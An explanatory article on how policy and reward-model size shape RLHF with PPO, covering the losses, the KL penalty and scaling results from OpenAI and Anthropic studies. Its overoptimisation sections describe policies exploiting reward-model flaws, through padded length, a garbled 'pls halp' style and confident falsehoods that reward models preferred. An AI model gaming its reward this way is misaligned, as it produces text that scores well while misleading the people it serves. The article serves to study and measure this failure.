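# How model size affects reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO

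## What RLHF with PPO involves and where model size enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that this second model scores highly. Researchers developed the approach for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and had applied it to text by 2019. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that developers have since used it for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. To train the language model in the last step, the early large systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small, limited steps.

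A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A 6B model has six billion parameters. RLHF with PPO uses four models at once, so the question of whether a larger model gains more from RLHF is incomplete without specifying which of the four is larger.

### One prompt through three stages

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first date ever, a bike ride to the beach the next day, and asks for tips. The post is the prompt, and the response is a summary of fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

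Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A pretrained model has learned to continue text of every kind, so researchers train it further on examples of the response they want, here the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The result is the SFT model. For the beach post, the 6.7B SFT model wrote a serviceable 25-word summary that covered the date with a girl the poster had met a few days earlier, the beach, and what to bring, but left out that this was his first date.

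The next stage builds the reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. Researchers take the SFT model and give it an output layer that produces a single number, the reward, instead of a next token. Labellers compare summaries of the same post. Suppose one of them sees the summary above beside another that does mention the first date, and prefers the other. Training then pushes the two scores apart by minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

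loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt instead of comparing two at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt.

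The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing, so researchers have to choose where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of human-written summaries. Others set it at the starting model's score, so a reward of 2 in one paper can't be compared directly with a reward of 2 in another.

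Then comes reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a fresh summary of the beach post, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The reward that PPO maximises includes a deduction for drifting away from the starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

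π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, measured in nats. A response with a log ratio of 10 nats is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the price of such drift. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and from wandering into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

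The main studies used very different values for the KL penalty coefficient, β. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so a policy 50 nats from its start lost one point of reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001, which subtracts a twentieth of a point at the same distance, and suspected they could have dropped the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in nearly all their runs.

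After PPO, the 6.7B policy summarised the beach post in 28 words. The summary mentioned the first date, the cycling and the nerves, and ended with "Thanks!"

### The clipped update

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program reads a summary's score only at the marker that ends the text. This single score doesn't show which of the thirty-odd tokens earned it, so PPO adds a value model, which uses the prompt and the response so far to estimate the reward still to come. A token has a positive advantage A if the result after it is better than that estimate, and a negative advantage if the result is worse.

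PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. For each token PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more. A token that turned out badly brings no further gain once its probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum covers the remaining case. If an update has pushed a bad token *up*, to 0.15 say, the unclipped term is the lower of the two and the full cost counts. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), described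 the result as a pessimistic bound: it ignores a large change when the change would flatter the objective and includes it when the change does harm.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself in one update. The KL penalty instead lowers the reward according to the policy's total distance from the SFT model, regardless of how many updates it took to get there.

### Four models and their sizes

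During PPO, the computer has to hold the policy, the reward model, the value model and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the SFT model that supplies π₀ for the penalty. Each model has its own size, but in practice the sizes tend to change in pairs. The reference model is the policy's starting point, so it grows with the policy. The value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, as it did in Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., and in that case it grows with the reward model. Enlarging the reward model in such an experiment also enlarges the value model, so any gain may come partly from better credit assignment to individual tokens.

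Many of these choices are made to save compute and memory. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, all with the same 6B reward model and a 6B value model. With the 175B policy, the four models together take up 362 billion parameters in memory. If all four were 175B, the total would be 700 billion. They also found that 175B reward models, though potentially more accurate, trained less stably and made poor starting points for a value model. In early tests, the 6B reward models led to equally strong policies.

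That leaves three ways to run an experiment on size.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Reward model | Ouyang and colleagues: policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B, reward model of 6B. Bai and colleagues: seven policies from 13M to 52B, reward model of 52B. Gao and colleagues: policies of 1.2B and 6B, reward model of 12M, then again with 3B |
| Reward model | Policy | Gao and colleagues: reward models from 3M to 3B, policy of 1.2B |
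| Both, in step | Neither | Stiennon and colleagues: 1.3B and 6.7B. Huang and colleagues: 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B. Bai and colleagues: seven sizes from 13M to 52B |

Scaling the policy and the reward model together doesn't show which of the two mattered, though it is natural for someone who wants the best system at each budget. Suppose a small policy with a small reward model wins 60% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and a large policy with a large reward model wins 70%. Three explanations would fit these results. The larger reward model may account for the whole gain, in which case the small policy with the large reward model would also have won 70%, and the large policy with the small reward model only 60%. The larger policy may account for the whole gain, in which case those two results would be reversed. Or the gain may require both, because a policy can be too weak to follow a good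 reward model, in which case both mixed pairs would have won 60%.

Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by running two sets of experiments. They trained every policy against a 52B reward model in one set, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in the other. For policies smaller than 52B, comparing the two runs at the same policy size isolates the effect of the larger reward model.

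Even when the reward model is held fixed, it may score a small policy's responses less accurately than a large policy's. A reward model is most accurate on text like its training data, and Bai and colleagues collected nearly all of their training data from 52B models. The responses of a 13M policy look quite different.

Model size also affects the starting point, since larger SFT models write better responses before any reinforcement learning. If PPO raises a small policy's win rate from 40% to 60% and a large one's from 60% to 70%, the large policy ends up better but gains less. A study that reports only final scores can't show this difference in gains.

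### What the measures measure

The score that PPO optimizes is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people would prefer. The loss function above assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another is σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' rewards. Under this model, people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1.

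A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed alternative. Elo, the rating system used in chess, expresses win rate on a scale with no upper limit, where a lead of D rating points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Setting this equal to the formula that predicts win rate from a difference in reward gives about 174 Elo points per unit of reward, the conversion that Bai and colleagues use.

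| Reward gap | Predicted win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Raising a win rate from 50% to 55% takes 35 Elo points, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes about 130, so equal gains in percentage points can reflect very different amounts of progress. Average reward differences can also mislead. If a model scores 3 points higher than its rival on half the prompts and 1 point lower on the other half, its average lead is 1 point, but its predicted win rate is 61%. The 73% win rate for a 1-point lead applies to a single pair of responses, or to a lead that is about the same on every prompt.

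The conversion also assumes that the reward model is accurate. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out comparisons and found that, for models trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted probabilities very nearly matched how often people chose each response. During PPO, the policy improved, but its Elo scores from crowdworkers' comparisons did not match the reward model's predictions. A proxy reward from late in training is therefore an untested prediction of human preference.

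Human evaluation is expensive, especially for a study that needs hundreds of measurements. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of Ouyang and colleagues' 6B reward model as the truth and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. The 6B model's score is called the gold reward, and it can be computed for any response at almost no cost. It can't reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the proxies. The labels also differ from human ones because they always favor the response with the higher gold score, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves.

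How often human judges disagree depends on the project. Researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' work, while Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% in Bai and colleagues' work. Judges also miss faults. The crowdworkers had instructions to reward honest answers but often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models with human-written summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues compared theirs with the 175B SFT model, so a 60% win rate in one study isn't comparable to 60% in the other. Elo has a milder form of the same weakness, since the ratings depend on which models and judges were in the pool.

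The human author's summary of the beach post is 21 words long, the SFT model's is 25, and the policy's after PPO is 28. The PPO summary is the fullest, but one of its words thanks the reader. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their policies' win rate over human summaries fell by about five percentage points. They also found that length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training at 6.7B.

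The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7B reward model chose the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model chose it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans. Length can therefore affect results both when the policy learns to write longer answers and when a judge rewards them. If the larger policy in a study also writes longer answers, part of its higher win rate may be due to length, and readers can't tell how much without a length-controlled figure.

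Benchmark scores, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, don't depend on a judge, but they cover only some of what people ask models to do. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A policy can become much more useful for writing and brainstorming without its benchmark scores changing, and people can come to prefer it even as those scores fall.

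### When the two curves part

Plot the proxy reward and the gold reward of one training run on the same chart, both starting from zero, with KL divergence along the bottom. At first they climb together. Then the gold curve begins to lag, flattens and turns down, and the proxy curve keeps rising as if nothing had happened. Training past the gold peak is overoptimisation. (How the shape depends on the size of the reward model is the subject of Gao and colleagues' measurements, which have a section to themselves.)

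Suppose the proxy reward is 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 at three points in a run, and the gold reward is 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The proxy–gold gap is then 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, so it was already growing while the policy was still improving. A wide gap shows that the reward model overestimates the gold reward, but only the fall in gold reward from 0.9 to 0.6 shows that training made the policy worse. Studies of model size sometimes report the gap and sometimes the point where gold reward peaks, and one can change without the other.

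In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise text against an early reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but people liked them less after heavier training, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy still earns high proxy rewards on new prompts, but the proxy can reward poor responses. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody.

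KL divergence is a convenient horizontal axis, but it isn't an absolute measure of effort. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. To reach a similar result, PPO also uses far more KL than best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Comparing different training methods at equal KL is therefore misleading, though such comparisons are sound within a single method.

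### Where PPO stands in 2025 and 2026

PPO is no longer the default method for RLHF. Two families of methods have replaced it in many uses, partly because both require fewer models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain that the best possible policy under a KL-penalised reward has a known mathematical form, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities and substituted into the pairwise loss. DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training.

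Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses a reward but has no value model. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. This saves considerable memory, because the value model in reasoning models is commonly about as large as the policy, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). After DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO in early 2025, open-source developers largely stopped using value models.

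Interest in value models has since revived. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of computing advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On mathematics problems with a 3B model, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model once batches reached about 1,000 responses, but it only matched the versions that relied less on the value model. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO kept its lead until the largest batch, about 2,000 responses. The rewards in these runs came from automatic checks of the result, not a model of human preference, so the runs provide evidence about the value model but not about overoptimisation of a learned reward.

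DPO and GRPO each change which model sizes there are to choose. DPO uses only the policy and its reference model. GRPO on human preferences removes the value model but keeps the reward model, whose size is still chosen separately from the policy's.

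## OpenAI's summarisation and instruction-following models, 2020–2022

In 2020 OpenAI researchers enlarged the policy, the reward model and the value model together. In 2022 they enlarged the policy but used a 6B reward model throughout. In both projects, the main finding was that people preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger model without it. This doesn't show that RLHF helps small models most, and some less well-known results in the same two papers suggest the opposite.

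### Reddit summaries at 1.3B and 6.7B

Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Over half the posts came from a forum about relationships. Labellers compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries. The policy, reward model and value model each had 1.3B parameters in one system and 6.7B in the other. The main test was how often people preferred a model's summary to the post author's.

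The 1.3B policy won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7B policy won roughly 70%. Huang and colleagues later reproduced the work with open models and found the same rise with size. Labellers also rated the overall quality of summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's and 23% of the human-written ones.

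Because the policies had learned to write longer summaries, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the regression lowered the 6.7B policy's preference rate to about 65%.

On the Elo scale, a 61% win rate puts the 1.3B policy 78 points above the human summaries, 43% puts the large supervised model 49 points below them, and 70% puts the 6.7B policy about 147 points above them. The small RLHF model was thus about 127 points ahead of the large supervised one, and the large RLHF model was about 69 points ahead of the small one. The 6.7B model gained more from RLHF than the 1.3B model if its SFT model had led the 1.3B SFT model by less than 69 points, and less if the lead was larger. The 61% and 43% win rates aren't enough to determine which model gained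 more, because neither is for an SFT model from which a policy started.

The paper's appendix has a better comparison. Without further training, the same models summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| News summaries | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model's average score | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Score after PPO | 4.86 | 5.25 |
| Gain | 0.60 | 0.84 |
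| Added length, in characters | 28 | 48 |

The larger system gained more, though it also added more text. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that scores rose by 1.28 points per 100 characters for the 1.3B policy and 0.87 for the 6.7B policy. Adjusting the scores at these rates, to compare each policy with its SFT model at equal summary length, reduces the gains to about 0.24 points for the 1.3B policy and 0.42 for the 6.7B policy. The larger system still gained more, but the difference is small, neither system had trained for this task, and there was only one main run at each size.

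The comparison is also between whole systems, since the reward and value models grew along with the policy. The training settings differed too. The small policy trained on batches of 512 summaries and the 6.7B policy on batches of 256, and the researchers chose the learning rates through a little experimentation and rough extrapolation. With the same KL coefficient of 0.05, the small policy ended 18 nats from its starting point and the 6.7B policy ended 14 nats from its own. The 6.7B policy wrote better summaries despite moving less, which is consistent with a better reward model, a better starting point or better-chosen settings.

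The supervised models also had worse human data, so some of the 127-point lead may not come from PPO. They learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the reward model learned from thousands of hours of careful comparisons by labellers whom OpenAI had trained and paid. A fair test would have trained a supervised model on summaries that the same labellers spent the same time writing, but Stiennon and colleagues judged this too expensive. A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) still left open whether reinforcement learning on comparisons beats imitating an equal number of good demonstrations.

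### What a larger reward model gets right

To measure the effect of reward-model size separately, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160M to 13B parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, doubling the size raises accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons, and going from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters should add about four points.

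The agreement rates for the two main reward models roughly support this. In each row below, a single model wrote both summaries in every pair, and the figures show how often the reward model chose the summary that a labeller preferred.

| Who wrote the summaries | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B SFT model | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
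| 6.7B policy after PPO | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The 6.7B reward model does about as well as a second human in every row, although the human figures are uncertain by up to six points. Both reward models do much worse on summaries from the trained policy, and so do people, presumably because PPO leaves fewer bad summaries and the remaining differences are subtle. But PPO depends on the reward model being right about this kind of text, so a reward model that scores 70% on SFT summaries gives weaker guidance late in training than one would expect from that score.

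Reward models also have specific faults that average accuracy doesn't show, and making the model larger doesn't remove all of them. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, so a policy trained against it would usually be rewarded for adding the question. The 6.7B model preferred the original 74.5% of the time. Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The 1.3B model preferred the single title 84.6% of the time, but the 6.7B model did so only 58.4% of the time.

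### Training too hard against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier 1.3B reward model in their overoptimisation experiment. Policies trained with KL coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the SFT model. The most heavily trained policy whose summaries they published ended 250 nats away.

As the penalty weakened, labellers' preference for the policies' summaries over the human ones first rose and then fell, until it was the opposite of what the reward model predicted. Much of the later work replaces the labellers with a gold reward model.

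The 250-nat policy wrote all its summaries in the same very odd style, which the reward model scored highly. For a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". For a post by a user with a broken fridge, it begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the published examples go on to complain about something "negatively effecting" the writer's life and end with "pls halp". You can still tell what each post was about, so the policy was still summarising.

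The researchers blamed the reward model's limited capacity and its training data, which consisted of a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. A larger reward model might help with the capacity, but only new comparisons can widen the range of summaries. The training set for their final reward models included about 8,300 new comparisons between summaries from two policies that they had trained against the earlier reward model.

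ROUGE, an older automatic measure, fails in the same way as learned rewards. It scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used it on their reward models.

The KL experiment showed that overoptimisation happens, but not how it depends on reward model size, because it used only a 1.3B reward model. A 6.7B reward model might have postponed the peak, raised it, or done neither. Gao and colleagues studied this question two years later.

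### Three policies with one reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and moved from summarisation to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The training set had roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with ranked responses, and PPO used another 31,000 prompts without labels. The 1.3B, 6B and 175B policies each generated 256,000 responses during PPO.

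The name InstructGPT mostly refers to a variant that mixes PPO updates with ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data. The researchers added this training because plain PPO had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The addition made little difference to which responses labellers preferred.

Ouyang and colleagues report these win rates for InstructGPT at 175B. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, and the two models in the table are 175B GPT-3 models that the researchers fine-tuned on them.

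| Opponent, also 175B | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% ± 4 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

The paper reports results for the 1.3B and 6B policies only in a graph of each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model. On that graph, the 1.3B InstructGPT has a higher win rate than the 175B GPT-3, which is about 135 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would. PPO for the 175B policy also took only 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

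This was sound advice on how to spend a budget in 2022. For a company with a pretrained model and customers with instructions to follow, RLHF was a better buy than a bigger model. But the comparison reveals little about which model size gains most, because the 175B GPT-3 is easy to beat. It was not trained to follow instructions, and may respond to a request by continuing the text, for instance with more requests. Giving GPT-3 a good prompt with a few examples, without any training, cut the 175B InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%, or its lead from about 300 Elo points to about 155. So better prompting alone could have provided roughly half of the 175B model's apparent improvement. A small model can overtake such a weak baseline without gaining more than a large model does, and the 175B InstructGPT also beat it easily.

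The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

A small instruction-following model that people prefer overall to a much larger model can still do far worse on a particular task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. An InstructGPT model of about 1.3B parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175B GPT-3. The 175B InstructGPT scored 35.6%, so the instruction-following training hadn't helped at that size either. These InstructGPT models may not have been trained with PPO, since OpenAI also used the name for earlier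 versions with supervised training only.

### Why the reward model stayed at 6B

Ouyang and colleagues decided against a 175B reward model because of its cost and unstable training. The 6B reward models trained well across a wide range of learning rates. They also point out that sharing one reward model across policies makes the effect of policy size easier to see. Bai and colleagues ran PPO with a 52B reward model in the same year, so instability was not inevitable at large sizes.

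The early finding that a 6B reward model produced equally strong policies was reported without numbers, so it's hard to know how close the comparison was. Disagreement among labellers may be one reason for the result. In a separate test, 6B reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. When people disagree that often, a larger reward model has little room to predict one person's choices more accurately. It could still be harder for the policy to exploit over a long run of PPO, which accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't measure.

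This reward model was more than four times the size of the 1.3B policy but 29 times smaller than the 175B policy. Labellers still preferred the trained 175B policy to the 175B SFT model 73.4% of the time, so a reward model doesn't need to be as large as the policy to improve it, at least over a training run of this length.

### What each policy gained and lost

The benchmark results cover every model size, before and after PPO. The most striking are from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite answers based on a popular misconception. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic scorer rated both true and informative.

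| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| SFT model | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Plain PPO | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining data) | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

The three SFT models score almost the same, so the gains over them are easy to compare. Plain PPO added 26 points at 1.3B, 32 at 6B and 48 at 175B, while InstructGPT added 2, 21 and 42 respectively. With the same reward model at every size, the largest policy gained the most under both methods.

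The exact figures warrant caution because, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the automatic scorer overstated PPO's gains. When people judged the answers, InstructGPT's improvements over GPT-3 were small but significant, except at 1.3B, where it did slightly worse. The SFT models in the table also aren't quite the policies' starting points, because PPO began from versions with shorter supervised training and some pretraining data mixed in.

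The prompt also matters. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, plain PPO gained most at the smallest size, with 50 points over the SFT model at 1.3B and 38 at both larger sizes. InstructGPT's gains still grew with size under that prompt, from a loss of 5 points at 1.3B to a gain of 11 at 175B. I would put more weight on the InstructGPT pattern, which also held under a third prompt, than on either set of plain PPO results.

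PPO also lowered scores on some benchmarks, by amounts that varied with model size. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, plain PPO lowered GPT-3's score by 11 points at 1.3B, 10 at 6B and 18 at 175B when the prompt included worked examples. Mixing in pretraining data restored the scores at all three sizes. Without examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered most of the loss at 175B but almost none at 1.3B or 6B. Bai and colleagues, using different benchmarks that year, found losses mainly in their small models.

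## Anthropic's assistants from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, compared with two or three in each of OpenAI's two studies. The sizes ranged from 13M to 52B parameters, each about four times the one before. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF policies to their starting models at every size, and the improvement in Elo was roughly the same for small and large policies. However, the small policies were harder to train and got worse at other tasks.

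The preference data came from open-ended conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

The policies started from models trained by context distillation instead of SFT on human demonstrations. The researchers gave a 52B pretrained model a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and recorded its probabilities for the next token. They then trained models of all seven sizes, including the 13M one, to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

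The reward models also ranged from 13M to 52B. On the helpfulness data, their accuracy roughly followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

With natural logarithms, doubling the reward model's size adds half a percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the data adds one point. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, doubling the size added more than doubling the data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on those summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. The benefit of a larger reward model therefore depends on the data, and the rate of improvement on one dataset does not reliably predict the rate on another.

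Larger reward models were also better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13M reward model and 1.5% for the 52B one.

### Splitting the preference data in half

To find out when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, Bai and colleagues randomly split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first reward model to train the policy with PPO and the second only to score the policy's responses. Both scores should rise if the policy learns to write responses that people would prefer, but only the first should rise if it learns to exploit quirks of the first reward model.

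The researchers ran this test under both designs, one with a 52B reward model for every policy and one with a reward model the same size as the policy. They scored each policy with second reward models of all seven sizes, which gave 49 combinations per design.

The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. The same pattern appeared with policies of different sizes when both reward models had 52B parameters. Such a gap can open while the policy is still improving, so it doesn't show that training beyond 150,000 samples did harm.

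Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust, though they did not report the divergence point for each size. One piece of evidence is that, after 200,000 samples, the larger of the second reward models separated the scores of large and small policies more clearly. This shows that they were better at telling policies apart, but not that they were harder to exploit. The comparison between the two designs gives more direct evidence. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model, while policies of the same sizes trained against a 52B reward model scored better. But the 52B reward model used for evaluation had the same size and pretraining as the one used for training, which may partly explain the higher scores.

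The researchers also warned that the two reward models might share errors, which would make the test inconclusive. There was good reason to expect this, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who nearly always judged responses from 52B models, and both reward models started from the same kind of pretrained model.

The paper includes a possible example of such an error. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation but states that there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward models strongly preferred the second response. If both halves of the data lead to this mistake, a policy can learn to write confident falsehoods without a gap between the two scores.

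Human judges provide a stronger check. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of their final 52B policy from different points in training. The reward model overestimated the improvement, but much of the discrepancy came from a difference in the conversations being scored, not from exploitation of the reward model. During training, the policy had added one response to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the versions they compared. When the reward model scored those whole conversations, its estimate came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings.

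### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of KL divergence for much of training. A policy that had gained one point of reward at 4 nats would thus have gained about two at 16 nats.

They explained this with a series expansion. Let δ(y) be the change in the probability of response y, so that π(y) = π₀(y) + δ(y). For small changes,

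reward gain = Σ δ(y) · r(y)

KL ≈ ½ · Σ δ(y)² / π₀(y)

Doubling every δ doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL, so the reward gain is proportional to √KL. The KL has no term proportional to δ because probabilities must sum to one, so the increases and decreases cancel. The reward has such a term because the starting model is not yet optimised for reward, so a small change in the right direction improves it.

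A hypothetical model chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the better one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0.

| Probability of the better response | Reward gain | KL in nats | Gain divided by √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 |

The ratio is almost constant at first, then falls as the change becomes too large for the approximation.

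The slope of the line has a simple meaning, which follows from a result by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that when a policy optimally trades reward against KL and optimisation is light, any property of its responses changes in proportion to the covariance between that property and the reward. Applying this to the reward itself gives

reward gain ≈ s · √(2 · KL)

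where s is the standard deviation of the reward among the starting model's responses to a prompt. In the example above, s is 0.5 and the slope is 0.71. A starting model whose responses vary more in quality offers more to gain at the same KL.

A small-change argument is hard to apply to real PPO runs, which often reach a KL of tens of nats. At 20 nats, a typical response is hundreds of millions of times as likely as under the starting model. The line can still be straight at such large KL if the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, because the formula for the optimal policy is then exact at any KL. PPO isn't guaranteed to find that policy, so the straight lines remain mainly an empirical finding. Gao and colleagues later used the square root of KL in their fitted laws for gold reward, where the curve eventually bends down.

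Bai and colleagues also found that policies of different sizes had roughly parallel lines when they shared a reward model. If this holds in general, a developer can predict the result of an expensive training run from a cheap one. Suppose a small policy starts at a reward of 0 and reaches 2 at 25 nats. A large policy that starts at 1 should reach about 3 at 25 nats, and the developer only has to measure its starting reward to make this prediction.

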